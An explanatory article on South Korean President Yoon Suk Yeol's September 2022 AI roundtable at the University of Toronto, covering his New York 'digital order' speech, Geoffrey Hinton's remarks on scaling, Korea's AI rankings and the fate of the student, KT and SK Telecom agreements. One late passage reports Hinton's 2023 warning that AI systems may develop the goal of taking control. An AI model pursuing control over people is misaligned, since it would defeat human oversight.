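# Yoon Suk Yeol's September 2022 AI roundtable at the University of Toronto

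## The New York speech and the reasons for going to Toronto

On 22 September 2022 the president of South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol, met the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and other Canadian specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Toronto, for a roundtable titled "AI for the Better Future of Humanity". A day earlier, at New York University, Yoon had called for a new "digital order", meaning shared international norms under which digital technology serves freedom and human rights. The presidential office presented the Toronto roundtable as a first step towards that order. Yoon also told the hosts that he had a different aim, to learn how South Korea could become a leading country in AI. The meeting took place about ten weeks before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, so it shows what one government wanted from AI and from rules for AI shortly before the subject became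 common at summits.

Yoon, a former prosecutor general, won the presidency in March 2022 and took office that May. Canada was the last stop on a three-country tour. The tour began in London, where he attended the funeral of Queen Elizabeth II (The Diplomatic Insight, 2022). He spoke at the United Nations General Assembly in New York on 20 September and at NYU the next day, flew to Toronto on 22 September, and went to Ottawa on 23 September for a summit with Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. The University of Toronto was first on his Canadian schedule, according to Lee in *President Yoon Begins 2-Day Visit to Canada... Korea-Canada Summit on the 23rd*.

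Trudeau's office had announced the visit on 16 September in a notice distributed by CNW (2022). The office called it Yoon's first bilateral visit abroad since the election and said the two leaders would discuss electric-vehicle batteries, critical minerals, "emerging technologies", supply chains, North Korea and the war in Ukraine. It did not mention AI by name. For the federal government this was mostly a trade and security visit, and the AI stop seems to have mattered more to the Korean side.

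### The New York Initiative

Yoon had begun talking about digital technology at the UN. In *Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol Before the 77th Session*, Yoon (2022) told the General Assembly that narrowing the digital divide between nations was among its most urgent tasks, and asked the most digitally advanced countries to give more help with education, technology transfer and investment. He did not mention AI in that speech either.

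The NYU speech the next day was titled "New York Initiative" and subtitled "Solidarity for the Freedom of Digital Citizens". (Some press reports translate the subtitle as an "alliance" of digital free citizens.) Yoon spoke to about 100 people in the university's Kimmel Center, according to the student newspaper report *Korean president visits Kimmel, announces new NYU partnership* (Hardersen, 2022). The presidential office's English text, *Keynote Address by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Digital Vision Forum*, is roughly 500 words long.

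Yoon began with the speed of digital change. He said digital technology connects everything, scales without limit, and now reaches into politics, the economy, society and culture. He argued that people need "a new level of digital order" to embrace that change and still keep what he called the universal values of humanity (freedom, solidarity and human rights).

Yoon's first demand was that digital technologies "should contribute to expanding freedom". He warned that if "might and self-interest" govern these technologies, they will themselves become "a controlling power" and erode freedom. He proposed "a fair and reasonable framework of voluntary norms". In *Yoon underlines digital freedom at NYU forum*, Kan translated the same phrase for the Korea Herald as an "autonomously and rationally normative system", which sounds closer to self-regulation. Yoon did not ask for binding law in either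 version.

Yoon then said that everyone should have equal access to digital data, use them responsibly and create economic and social value with them. He called for discussion "on a different level" about using personal information as public data while still protecting it, but did not say what that discussion should conclude.

Yoon also said that the digital ecosystem "should not be monopolized by certain classes" and that anyone should be able to take part in it. He did not say which classes he meant; the phrase could cover large technology companies, rich countries or wealthy people within a country. He said digital change should not widen the gap between nations, and he wanted "intensive support" for digital access within and between countries, along with better digital education for the young.

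Yoon mentioned AI in only one sentence, late in the speech, saying that "humans and artificial intelligence will coexist side by side". He then said that the concept of work and jobs "should be redefined" and that countries need "joint endeavors" to develop responses to "digital risks". He did not list the risks, which might include job losses, surveillance, fraud or dangerous AI systems, and a government could support that call with any one of these in mind.

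The New York Initiative was hardly a proposal about AI. Most of what Yoon asked for concerns access to data, connections and schooling, which development agencies had worked on for years. Yoon named no institution to write the norms, no treaty and no deadline, so the 2022 text gave governments very little to act on. A short keynote can't fairly be expected to contain a draft convention, though, and Yoon did return to NYU a year later with five principles for a Digital Bill of Rights, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Yoon Announces Five Principles of Digital Rights Charter*.

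The Korean ministry responsible for following up on the speech treated it largely as a domestic assignment. Lee Jong-ho, the minister of science and ICT (information and communication technology), promised to "faithfully realize" the initiative and to push a digital strategy across the whole government, according to Cha, in *President Yoon*. The ministry said the strategy would appear before the end of the month, which was the first dated commitment to come out of the speech. Although the speech was about norms, the strategy was a competitiveness plan. An official told the Korea Herald, in Kan's report, that it aimed for world-class capability in AI, software and data use.

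### Digital Platform Government

The speech did contain one concrete programme, South Korea's own Digital Platform Government, which was the Yoon administration's plan to join up public services online. Koh Jean, who chaired the presidential committee in charge of the plan, explained in *Korea's new innovation strategy* (Koh, 2023) what problem it was meant to solve. South Korea already ranked among the top three countries in the UN's index of electronic government, but since the 2000s each ministry had built its own computer systems with its own affiliated agency. The tax, employment and welfare sites were each very good but shared data badly, so a citizen dealing with two ministries had to carry information from one to the other.

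Under the plan, the agencies would share the information with each other. "Our goal is to ensure that people do not submit documents," Koh told reporters in Seoul (Baek, 2023). Once the data were connected, the state could also offer people benefits before they applied. Koh wanted to open most government-owned data to private companies so that they could build public services into their own apps. He also wanted to move government systems to the cloud, where agencies would pay for what they used.

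Yoon had pledged the programme during the election campaign. At the committee's launch on 2 September 2022, less than three weeks before the New York speech, he wondered aloud whether President Kennedy had felt the same way when announcing the Moon programme. Lee's *Digital Platform Government Committee Launched* reports that Yoon defined the aim as efficient administration and a "digital democracy" in which anyone can take part in designing policy. Yoon also admitted that he did not yet know how much change it would bring.

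In New York, Yoon used the programme as his example of the digital order. He said it would bring "a new welfare system" that takes better care of marginalized people and open a new chapter of digital democracy, and that South Korea would share the results with the world, especially developing countries. The programme is less closely linked to the rest of the speech than Yoon suggested, since a ministry can stop asking for a tax certificate without international norms. It comes closest to the New York Initiative on personal data, because joining up government databases raises the question that Yoon had left open. Koh's answer was a system that would let people check who had looked at their information and why. Yoon could have proposed this to other governments in New York as a usable norm, but he left it out of the speech.

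South Korea also had an interest in exporting its technology. Yoon told the UN that the country had long been transferring its e-government technology to developing countries, and Koh wrote that it would make Digital Platform Government "a global standard". Whoever supplies the standard tends to supply the systems too. The talk of sharing could still be sincere, but Yoon's norms also suited South Korea's commercial interests from the start.

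In April 2023 the committee promised a single website for public services by 2026, according to *Government to create one-stop website for services*. The programme was vulnerable because it was tied to one president. South Korean administrations tend to introduce their own digital slogans, and the OECD's *Strengthening governance, investment, and skills for digital government* warns that frequent changes of national agenda could disrupt projects and waste the money already spent on them. Yoon's presidency ended early, in April 2025, when the Constitutional Court removed him over his declaration of martial law. In August 2026 the government of his successor, Lee Jae-myung, adopted a strategy for an "AI democratic government", according to 최 (2026) in *국민주권, AI로 구현… 'AI민주정부' 실현 본격화*, with round-the-clock AI handling of citizens' enquiries and a platform where people can propose and debate policy.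 Easier services and public participation were also Yoon's two selling points, so the idea has continued under a new name, with AI now its most prominent part.

### The partnership between NYU and KAIST

At the NYU forum, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a state-founded university and one of South Korea's best for science, celebrated a new partnership with NYU and signed a cooperation agreement with New York City. KAIST had earlier planned to open a New York campus alone, and Times Higher Education described the joint plan as a departure from that. According to NYU, about 50 faculty members from the two universities would start joint research in fields including AI, neuroscience, cybersecurity and wireless communications, and there would be a campus in the city by 2025. KED Global's *KAIST, NYU to operate joint campus in New York City from 2023* gave an earlier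 start date for the campus, in the first half of 2023.

The research and teaching went ahead. Yoon returned in 2023 for a second forum, at which NYU, KAIST and the South Korean government marked a new initiative on AI research. In September 2024 the two universities signed a memo creating a joint graduate degree in AI, with 12 research groups, each led by one person from NYU and one from KAIST, as Panelo reported. The New York campus does not seem to have opened. KAIST still writes on its partnership page of laying the groundwork for a joint presence in New York, and the "KAIST-NYU Campus" it invites people to visit is on the third floor of a building in Daejeon, South Korea.

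### Why Toronto came next

Toronto was of interest to Yoon because of deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Deep learning uses artificial neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units, and "deep" refers to the number of layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. During training the computer compares each output with the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After enough examples the network can recognise a face or continue a sentence without anyone having written rules for either task.

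Hinton, an emeritus professor at Toronto, worked on such networks for decades, though for much of that time the prevailing view was that they were unpromising. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a deep network in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, and won by a wide margin. The big technology companies soon adopted the method. Hinton received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, two years after Yoon's visit (Kalvapalle, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*).

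The Koreans were at least as interested in who had paid for the work. AI research has gone through several "winters", periods of disappointing results and reduced funding. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds long-term research, began supporting a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception in 2004. The University of Toronto credits that programme with starting the deep-learning revolution. CIFAR now runs the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, the federal government's national programme for AI research and talent, which supports institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The Toronto institute, the Vector Institute, is a non-profit that opened in 2017 with public and company money to do research and train specialists. Kwon (2022) reported in *Yoon seeks cooperation with Canada in AI* that after the roundtable Choi Sang-mok, Yoon's senior secretary for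 economic affairs, concluded that Canada's continued investment through the AI winters had produced deep learning.

According to Lee, in *President Yoon*, the presidential office said Yoon went to the university as the first step in carrying out the New York Initiative. The same report lists two main goals for the whole Canadian trip: to lead the new digital order and to advance as an AI powerhouse. It quotes Yoon as saying he came to hear what lay behind Canada's success and to discuss how to improve South Korea's technology.

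The "first step" explanation is partly credible. Yoon asked the Toronto experts how AI could expand freedom and protect human rights, and the panel included a professor of law and technology. A country with strong AI companies also has more say when others write the rules, so the two goals can support each other.

The timing and the choice of host fit the catching-up motive better. Trudeau's office announced the Toronto stop five days before Yoon gave the New York speech, so the speech cannot have prompted the trip, although the Korean side may have planned the two together. CIFAR and the Vector Institute produce research and train researchers. When Yoon went to see Hinton in September 2022, Hinton was famous for making neural networks work. His warnings about existential risk from AI, which the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton to give scholarly talk* describes as capturing the world's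 attention, came the following year.

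## What was said at the University of Toronto

Yoon landed in Toronto on the afternoon of 22 September and had dinner with Korean Canadians that evening, according to Lee. That left a few hours at most for the university's event, which included a tour of robots, a panel discussion and presentations by five companies. It took place at Simcoe Hall, the university's administrative headquarters.

### The programme and the speakers

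Meric Gertler, the university's president, and Alex Mihailidis, its associate vice-president for international partnerships, first led Yoon through four demonstrations by professors and young researchers. Mihailidis and a postdoctoral researcher, Brokoslaw Laschowski, showed a wearable exoskeleton that helps people walk during rehabilitation. Xinyu Liu's group showed a soft robotic hand with a sense of touch, meant for robots that work around people. Jiachen Zhou, a graduate student, demonstrated a system that lets a self-driving vehicle perceive its surroundings through more than one kind of sensor. Yu Sun, who directed the university's Robotics Institute, showed a robot that handles objects so small that it has to work under an electron microscope. Each machine had a fairly narrow job, unlike the general-purpose systems that ChatGPT would make famous that winter.

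Leah Cowen, the university's vice-president for research and innovation, then moderated the roundtable. The panel included Garth Gibson, chief executive of the Vector Institute, and Elissa Strome, who ran the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy at CIFAR. Lisa Austin, who held the chair in law and technology at the university's law faculty, was its only lawyer. Lee Jong-ho, the science minister, spoke for the Korean government alongside Yoon.

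Hinton attended in person. The University of Toronto lists him among the speakers and quotes him at some length. The photographs in *South Korean President Yoon Suk-yeol visits U of T for AI roundtable* (Kalvapalle) show him at a podium while the other speakers sit around a table with Yoon. His part was probably closer to a short talk with a question or two than to a debate.

Representatives of LG, Samsung, Naver (which runs South Korea's main search engine) and the telephone companies KT and SK Telecom then presented ideas for AI research and collaboration to an audience that included students. Mihailidis closed by announcing a programme to bring Korean students to Toronto. Judging only by its agenda, the event was mostly about technology and business, although its title referred to a better future for humanity.

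Vic Fedeli, Ontario's minister of economic development, joined both the tour and the meeting. Less than two weeks earlier, he had finished leading a trade mission to South Korea and Japan, and he said people in South Korea had brought up Canada, AI, the university and the Vector Institute "at every single stop". He also said the Koreans wanted to send more students to Canada in science and engineering, including AI, and that he had told them the door was open. His account is weak evidence of demand, because hosts tend to tell a visiting minister what they think he would like to hear, but it is consistent with what Yoon said that afternoon.

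### Yoon's remarks

Most of Yoon's reported remarks were about why Canada had succeeded in AI. Lee reported that Yoon called Toronto the "mecca" of AI. Yoon said Canada led because it had recognised early how the technology could affect an economy and a society, and he called the persistence of researchers such as Hinton a "benchmark" for South Korea.

Yoon also said the university had "secured a key position in the global supply chain for AI technology and talent", and that South Korea's strength in information technology would complement Canada's supply of AI specialists. Kwon quotes him as promising that the new government would "spare no efforts" to support joint work on AI, and hoping that the university could become "the hub of economic and scientific cooperation" between the two countries. Yoon gave no budget for this support and did not explain what a hub would do.

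The digital order came up near the end. Yoon again offered his Digital Platform Government as an example for other countries, then said he wanted to hear the experts' thoughts on using AI to expand "the freedom of global citizens" and to guarantee human rights. Gertler had welcomed Yoon by praising his commitment to "openness, human rights, democracy and the rule of law". That praise now seems out of place because Yoon declared martial law in December 2024.

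Yoon's question about freedom and rights was the part of the visit closest to the purpose his office gave for it, but no reporter recorded an answer. Lee writes that Yoon went on to hold private discussions, and the experts may have answered him there. Hinton did reply publicly and in detail to Yoon's questions about Canada's success.

### Hinton on bigger networks

Hinton told the roundtable that the deep-learning revolution was only getting started. He said researchers now knew that neural networks work better when they are bigger and have more data and computing power, so "even with no new scientific insights, things are going to improve." He added that new insights would come, because tens of thousands of talented young people were working on the problem.

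A bigger network has more adjustable weights, so it can store more patterns. More data gives it more examples to learn from, and more computing power lets the developer adjust the weights over all those examples in a reasonable time. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had measured the effect for language models in 2020. They scored each model on how badly it predicted the next piece of a text, and found that with enough data and training this error shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights. Each tenfold increase in the number of weights therefore cuts the error by about 16 per cent.

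The improvement is predictable but quickly gets expensive. Developers also can't use a formula for prediction error to tell which new abilities a larger model will have, such as writing a working program. Hinton made a looser claim than Kaplan, saying only that bigger networks would work better.

That claim has held up well. Over the next four years, companies trained models with far more computing power, and by late 2026 the best could do long programming jobs and research-level mathematics that no system could manage in 2022. It's hard to say how much of this came from size alone, because researchers also kept having new ideas. From 2024 onwards, developers got large gains by rewarding models for reasoning correctly through a problem step by step, and by letting them compute for longer before answering. Hinton's second prediction therefore came true as well, which meant the first was never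 tested on its own.

Hinton also expected a revolution, in the long term, in "neuromorphic" chips, which are built to work like a neural network. An ordinary computer keeps its memory and processor apart and uses much of its time and energy moving numbers between them. A neuromorphic chip copies the arrangement in a brain, where the connections that store what a person has learned also do the computing. Hinton thought South Korea might have "a big role to play" in this field, and pointed out that Sebastian Seung, Samsung's head of research and a leading expert in it, was in the room.

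South Korea did get a big role in AI hardware, though so far with a more conventional product. The Korea Economic Institute's *Timeline of the South Korean Government's AI Efforts* credits the country with high-bandwidth memory chips that power some of the most advanced AI. These are stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data very fast. They ease the bottleneck that neuromorphic chips are supposed to remove, but they keep the basic computer design that large AI models still run on in 2026.

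### Why Canada led, and what Seoul made of it

Asked how Canada had got ahead, Hinton gave three reasons. He said leading researchers want to live in Canada because its society is tolerant and liberal. Hinton, who is British, had moved to Toronto from the United States in 1987. He also credited the federal government with funding curiosity-driven basic research, and CIFAR with funding research on neural computation from 2004.

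Choi Sang-mok, Yoon's economic secretary, made his point about the AI winters in a briefing straight after the meeting. He credited Canada's success to stable, long-term investment in core technologies and to attracting talented people. Hinton had said something similar, but he was talking about money for scientists to follow their own interests. A ministry can choose "core technologies" in advance, and in 2004 few ministries would have chosen neural networks.

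On 28 September, less than a week after the roundtable, Yoon's government published the digital strategy that the science ministry had promised after the New York speech. K-ERC's *Science Ministry unveils W1.32tr plan on AI technology* puts planned spending up to 2026 at 1.02 trillion won (about $700 million) for AI chips and 302 billion won (about $210 million) for the next generation of AI. The government also set numerical targets for the technologies it had chosen. Cha, in *Ministry of Science and ICT Announces Digital Strategy*, reports that one target was to reach 93 per cent of the American level in a group of key technologies that included AI, quantum computing and the metaverse.

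A government that starts behind may have good reasons to work this way, because it can see which methods succeeded elsewhere and doesn't need to wait for curiosity-driven research to find them. But the lesson about steady funding should apply to either approach, and Yoon's government had trouble following it. In October 2023, just over a year after the Toronto roundtable, Baek reported that the government planned to cut the next year's AI research budget and that people in the industry feared more experts would leave the country.

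### Sixth place and the top three

Choi also told reporters that South Korea ranked about sixth in the world in AI, and that he expected it to become one of the top three. The English version of Lee's article attributes the ranking to the "Standard Artificial Intelligence Index", where "Standard" is almost certainly an error for "Stanford". No well-known index has the name in the article, and six days later Yoon gave the same rank and, according to K-ERC, cited Stanford University's AI Index Report from 2021.

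Stanford, however, did not publish an overall ranking in 2021. ETRI (2021), a Korean state research institute, examined the index in detail and found that Stanford had deliberately avoided giving each country a single score. Stanford instead offered an online tool with 22 indicators for 26 countries, of which 14 covered research, six the economy and two the inclusion of women.

The tool first puts every indicator on the same scale. If x is a country's figure, say its number of AI patents, the country gets

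100 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

so the best country scores 100 and the worst 0. The user then decides how much each indicator should count. Someone who cares about totals will favour large countries, and someone who prefers figures per head will favour small ones. "Sixth" is therefore the result of somebody's choice of weights, quite possibly the tool's default setting, and neither Choi nor Yoon is on record explaining the choice.

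South Korea's data were also incomplete. It had figures for only 15 of the 22 indicators, which was below Stanford's cut-off, but Stanford included it because of its importance in AI. ETRI concluded that an overall comparison with the United States was impossible. Five of the seven missing indicators were economic: AI hiring, private investment in total and per head, and the number of funded start-ups in total and per head. The other two counted papers on deep learning, which Yoon had gone to Toronto to discuss.

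Sixth place was still a plausible rank. Baek reported that in June 2023 the British firm Tortoise, using a different index, also put South Korea sixth, just behind Canada. But the government's target of rising from sixth to third was not tied to a fixed measure, which it would need to track its progress.

The 2022 strategy set 2027 as the target date for third place, and Yoon repeated the aim in September 2024 when he launched a presidential committee on AI. His successor's government kept it. *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI strategy committee's (국가인공지능전략위원회) action plan for 2026 to 2028, gives a leap into the world's top three as its vision.

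South Korea came third, behind the United States and China, in Stanford's count of notable AI models released in 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea ranks third in notable AI models* (2026). It had been fourth the year before. The Korean science ministry then asked Stanford to recheck its count, and The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* reports that South Korea's figure was to rise from five models to eight. In August 2026, Kim (2026) reported in *AAII* an assessment of the country as a "solid third".

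These results are real progress, but they don't show that South Korea moved from sixth to third on one scale. Counting notable models is a much narrower test than combining 22 indicators, and a country can rank third on it and still be far behind the first two. The current science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon on South Korea's 'Top 3' AI Status* (2026) that South Korea was now seriously in the competition, but that satisfaction was "still far off".

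### Risk, and Hinton's later warnings

Neither the university nor the Korean reporters mention any warning at the Toronto roundtable about the dangers of advanced AI. This is weak evidence that nobody there was worried, because part of the talk was private. The university also quotes nothing that Austin, Strome or Gibson said, and a specialist in law and technology is the person most likely to have raised privacy or surveillance in reply to Yoon's question about human rights. The accounts rest largely on the university's news office and on what Yoon's staff told the press, and neither had much reason to dwell on an awkward moment during the visit.

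Hinton's silence is easier to interpret because he later described what he had believed. He told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. Bloomberg Law's *Toronto Sees 'Big Moment' as Artificial Intelligence Startup Hub* (2023) recounts that he left Google that month, saying he wanted to be free to speak about the risks. Going by Hinton's account of his beliefs, he had no urgent warning of this kind to give Yoon in September 2022.

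The change had something to do with the hardware he had recommended to the Koreans. In lectures in 2023 Hinton compared brain-like chips with ordinary digital ones. Every brain-like chip has its own physical quirks, so the weights it learns are useless on another chip, much as one person can't copy their brain connections into someone else. With digital networks, a company can run thousands of identical copies on different data and then combine what they learn, so that every copy has all of it. Hinton had hoped that brain-like hardware would save energy, but he came to think that digital systems might be a better form of intelligence than the human one.

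In Toronto, Hinton presented the scaling claim as good news, since progress would continue even if nobody had another idea. For someone who fears very capable AI, the same claim means that progress would continue even if nobody had found a way to control it.

In June 2023, Hinton said on stage at the Collision technology conference in Toronto that AI systems would quite likely become smarter than people and have goals of their own. "They may well develop the goal of taking control," he said, according to Deschamps, in *World entering 'period of uncertainty' as AI makes advances*, "and if they do that we're in trouble." Hemmadi (2023), in *Existential risk of AI is 'not just science fiction': Hinton*, quotes him at the same conference calling progress in AI inevitable and "probably good", provided that people worked seriously on its bad side effects. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey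 Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* describes a lecture he gave at his own university that October, in which he returned to the existential risks.

Hinton declined South Korea's invitation to the AI summit it hosted in Seoul in May 2024, according to The Logic's *Champagne, Hinton to skip Korea AI summit; Bengio to participate*. In 2025 he pressed governments harder to act. According to iask.ca (2025), a site that summarises news reports, he called AI "potentially very dangerous" that June and urged Canada's AI minister to regulate it. In October he signed a public statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it.

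## The university and company agreements and their results

On the day of the roundtable, Toronto institutions also made three agreements with South Korean partners: a training programme for students, a research partnership with a telephone company and a gift of computer chips. None dealt with rules for digital technology. Each included a promise that outsiders could later check, so the agreements are a fair test of how much practical cooperation came out of the visit. Two were memorandums of understanding (MOUs), which are signed statements of intent that usually have no legal force.

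### The student programme

The University of Toronto made its agreement with IITP, the South Korean state institute that plans and funds research and training in information technology. According to the university, Mihailidis told the audience at Simcoe Hall that 30 Korean students would come in the fall of 2023 for "a custom-made program around AI and its applications". He hoped the program would then grow in both countries.

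The students came about four months late. In June 2023, 문 (2023), a professor at Sogang University in Seoul, which recruits for the programme, was advertising 30 places for a stay from late December 2023 to June 2024. U of T Engineering, the university's engineering faculty, announced the first group for January 2024. Neither explained the change of date, but the delay was short for a new course that has to fit two countries' academic calendars.

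The South Korean government pays for the students' support, which according to 문 was worth about 55 million won each (roughly $42,000 at the time) and covered tuition, living costs, flights and insurance. At that rate, 30 students would have cost about 1.65 billion won. Freelancers and graduate students from any department could apply, and the selection included a test in mathematics and coding.

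The university did what Mihailidis had announced. LG's *Fostering Innovative Talents through Partnership with University of Toronto's Applied AI Program* (2024) describes an event that spring for the 30 students, who were to work on ten projects for outside partners. A second group of 34 students finished in June 2025. U of T Engineering says its department of mechanical and industrial engineering has hosted more than 30 students a year since 2024.

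The 2025 students spent six months in Toronto. They took three graduate courses, could bring problems to drop-in AI clinics, and worked in teams on projects that outside organisations had proposed. On 18 June they presented the results of nine projects for six companies and a hospital.

One team built a model for the hospital, Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre, to predict which prostate cancer patients would die. The model had to combine measurements taken over time with the text written at each visit, and to allow for uneven gaps between visits. A simple model that uses only the order of results treats two tests a week apart like two tests a year apart, although a sharp change within a week may mean something different from the same change over a year. Eunseon Seong, one of the students, said the work gave the team "invaluable insights" into building AI for real clinics. The faculty did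 not say how accurate the model was or whether Sunnybrook went on to use it.

The company projects were more ordinary. Students matched job candidates to vacancies, scored the quality of online listings and looked for unusual events in security-camera footage. One team worked on knowledge distillation for LG's Toronto laboratory, which involves training a small network to imitate a large one so that the small one can run on a cheaper device. These projects are useful training and fit what Choi Sang-mok said about needing talented people, but they have little in common with the curiosity-driven research that Hinton had credited for Canada's lead.

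LG led three of the ten projects in 2024 and three of the nine in 2025, so the South Korean government was paying to send students to Toronto to work partly for a South Korean company. LG also presented jobs to the students at the 2024 event. This may suit the government, given the industry's fear that AI experts would leave the country. Judging whether the programme strengthened South Korea's workforce would require knowing where the students went afterwards, which nobody seems to have published.

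Sogang University's *2026년도 캐나다 University of Toronto AI 융합 교육프로그램 파견 교육생 추가모집 공고* (2025), a notice sent to universities across South Korea in July 2025, invited applications for January to June 2026. It gave the intake as about 25 a year, somewhat below the earlier groups. It was a supplementary call for up to ten more students, so the first round had perhaps not filled all the places. Decision making was now a required course, along with data science and deep learning, and young people leaving the care system could now apply. Neither the university nor IITP appears to have reported on how this group did.

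The programme has therefore brought at least 64 students to Toronto, and probably closer to 90. It is the clearest practical result of the visit, since the same two institutions carried out what they had announced in front of Yoon. However, they had presumably negotiated the MOU before he arrived and might have signed it without him. Mihailidis hoped for growth "across our two great countries", but so far the programme has only brought Koreans to Canada.

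### KT and the Vector Institute

KT, one of South Korea's main telephone companies, signed its agreement at the Vector Institute's offices in Toronto. It was the institute's first partnership with a South Korean company, according to The Korea Herald's *KT teams up with Canada's Vector Institute in AI push*. The two sides agreed to do joint research, train specialists and help start-ups, but gave no budget or deadline.

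KT and the Vector Institute planned to begin with speech recognition. KT already had a smart speaker, GiGa Genie, with more than three million users, and wanted to use what it had learned from it to improve its automated call centres and an AI assistant for phone calls. Oh's *KT Forms Global AI Alliance with Canada's 'Vector Institute'* also lists image recognition among the research plans. KT's staff would take Vector's courses, and KT would look for promising Canadian start-ups while helping South Korean AI companies expand abroad. Kim Chae-hee, KT's head of strategy, said the partnership would secure KT's "global competitiveness". This goal was close to the second of Yoon's two aims but had little to do with a digital order.

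The partnership became more formal in March 2023, when the Vector Institute (2023) announced a five-year agreement with KT. KT became a sponsor of the institute, but neither side has published how much it pays. Voice technology was still the research topic. Vector also said that KT was working towards a new AI laboratory in Ontario, and Cameron Schuler, a Vector executive, spoke of an "agreement to develop" it. KT does not seem to have opened the laboratory.

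By September 2023 the research had moved to language models. KT was developing a large Korean-language model called Mi:dm, and Vector's chief executive, Tony Gaffney, went to Seoul to discuss it. Asia Economy's *KT Collaborates with Canada's Vector Institute on Super Large AI* traces the meeting to the agreement of the previous September. It reports joint research on prompt engineering, which means wording instructions to get the best answers from a model without changing its weights. Few people would have made this central to a telephone company's research plan in September 2022, and the release of ChatGPT soon after the signing probably explains the change.

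According to the Vector Institute's *South Korea trip reaffirms Canada's global leadership in responsible AI* (2023), KT invited Gaffney to speak at an industry conference during that trip. He talked about managing the risks of AI and then joined a panel on safe AI led by Soonmin Bae, KT's head of AI research. Of everything that followed from the three agreements, this conference discussion came closest to the subject of Yoon's New York speech, but the institute reports no standard or joint position that came out of it.

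The Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* still lists KT as a Gold sponsor, the second of four levels. The report counts more than 30 industry sponsors and 17 joint projects with them, but describes no project with KT. The evidence shows that KT kept paying for at least three years and that it was doing some research with the institute in 2023. It is unknown whether any of this improved a KT product.

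KT's more visible research partners are now in South Korea. In August 2026 it gathered over 50 researchers from its own staff, Seoul National University and KAIST to present a year of joint work, Money Today (2026) reported. KT has said little about Vector since 2023, even though it evidently publicises research when it has something to present. The Toronto research may still be continuing, since companies often keep such work private.

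### SK Telecom's computing cluster

SK Telecom, a rival of KT, and its chip company Sapeon made the most ambitious promise, agreeing in an MOU to give the University of Toronto a free computing cluster. SK Telecom's press release, *SKT-사피온, 캐나다 토론토 대학과 인공지능 공동 연구 나선다* (2022), put the cluster's capacity at about 32,000 trillion operations a second and compared the cluster to a small AI data centre. The companies would also supply a cloud platform so that researchers could use the machines remotely. Son reported in *SK to build AI computing infrastructure with University of Toronto* that the cluster would be on the university's campus, but that SK Telecom did not say when it would arrive.

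Sapeon's chips are neural processing units, which mainly do the multiplying and adding inside a neural network. The cluster was to use two models, the X220 and the newer X330. TechInsights' *Sapeon Adds AI to Edge Servers* gives the X220's speed as 106 trillion operations a second. Reaching 32,000 trillion operations a second would have taken about 300 X220s or, because the X330 is about four times as fast, about 75 X330s. SK Telecom never published the mix of the two.

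TechInsights describes the X220 as a chip for inference, or running a network after training has fixed its weights. The gift made more sense for Sapeon than for Toronto's deep-learning specialists, since much of the research that made the university famous was about training. A network can't run on a new kind of chip until someone has written software to translate it, and the planned joint research included automatic ways of designing and adapting networks for Sapeon's hardware. According to Oh's *SKT and Sapion Provide NPU Farm to University of Toronto, Canada*, Sapeon's chief executive, Ryu Soo-jung, said that good results would help to widen the software base for its chips.

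The full cluster could not have existed for at least a year, because Sapeon was still developing the X330. The company launched the chip in November 2023, according to The Korea Times' *SK's semiconductor design unit launches AI chip* (2023).

An April 2023 company profile, Asia Economy's *[AI Revolution](19) Challenging Nvidia, Sapion Proves 4 Times Higher Performance*, suggests progress before then. It stated that Sapeon had signed the MOU with Toronto and was conducting joint research using the cluster. It also lists the X330 among products still to come, so any such research must have used X220s or prototypes. Sapeon could have sent a first batch to Toronto, or let researchers log in to machines in South Korea. The reporter may also have described the 2022 plan as if it were already under way. The article names no project or researcher.

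Sapeon did build a cluster in December 2022, but in South Korea. Intelligent Data Centres' *SAPEON launches X330 AI semiconductor for data centres* describes it as a "large-scale" cluster in a data centre belonging to SK Broadband, another SK group company, with a capacity of 7,600 trillion operations a second. That is less than a quarter of the capacity SK Telecom had offered to give away in Toronto three months earlier.

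There seems to be no public record that the university received or installed the chips. A small test batch could have arrived without a press release. But the promised cluster was most likely never built, since both sides had been quick to announce the plan and a cluster of that size would have been good publicity for them.

In December 2024 Sapeon completed a merger with Rebellions, another South Korean designer of AI chips, and the combined company took the Rebellions name. In its statement on the merger, Rebellions (2024) based its plans on its own next chip, REBEL, and mentioned neither Sapeon's chips nor Toronto. On its product page, Rebellions now presents servers built around REBEL and its earlier chip, ATOM. Nobody appears to have announced the end of Sapeon's X220 and X330. But the joint research was meant to adapt networks to those two chips, and Rebellions has little reason to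 pay for it now that it no longer promotes them.

The merger did serve SK Telecom's wider aim of using South Korean AI chips in its own business. By September 2026, four of its commercial services ran on Rebellions hardware and handled about 14 million requests a day (Wang, 2026, *Rebellions chips process over 4 billion tokens a day for SK Telecom*). KT had invested in Rebellions before the Toronto visit, so the two rivals that signed separate agreements there now both own part of the same chip maker. Neither outcome has an obvious connection to the MOU with the university.

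### Earlier and later ties

South Korean companies were working on AI in Toronto well before Yoon's visit. LG Electronics opened a laboratory there in August 2018. The following May, the group signed an MOU with the university on AI for offices and factories and set up a second laboratory for it (LG, 2019). Samsung also had a laboratory in the city. The engineering faculty already had a joint doctoral programme with KAIST when it announced the first IITP students. None of the laboratories resulted from the 2022 visit. If anything, LG's laboratory contributed to what followed the visit, since it was already there to offer projects and meet the students when they arrived.

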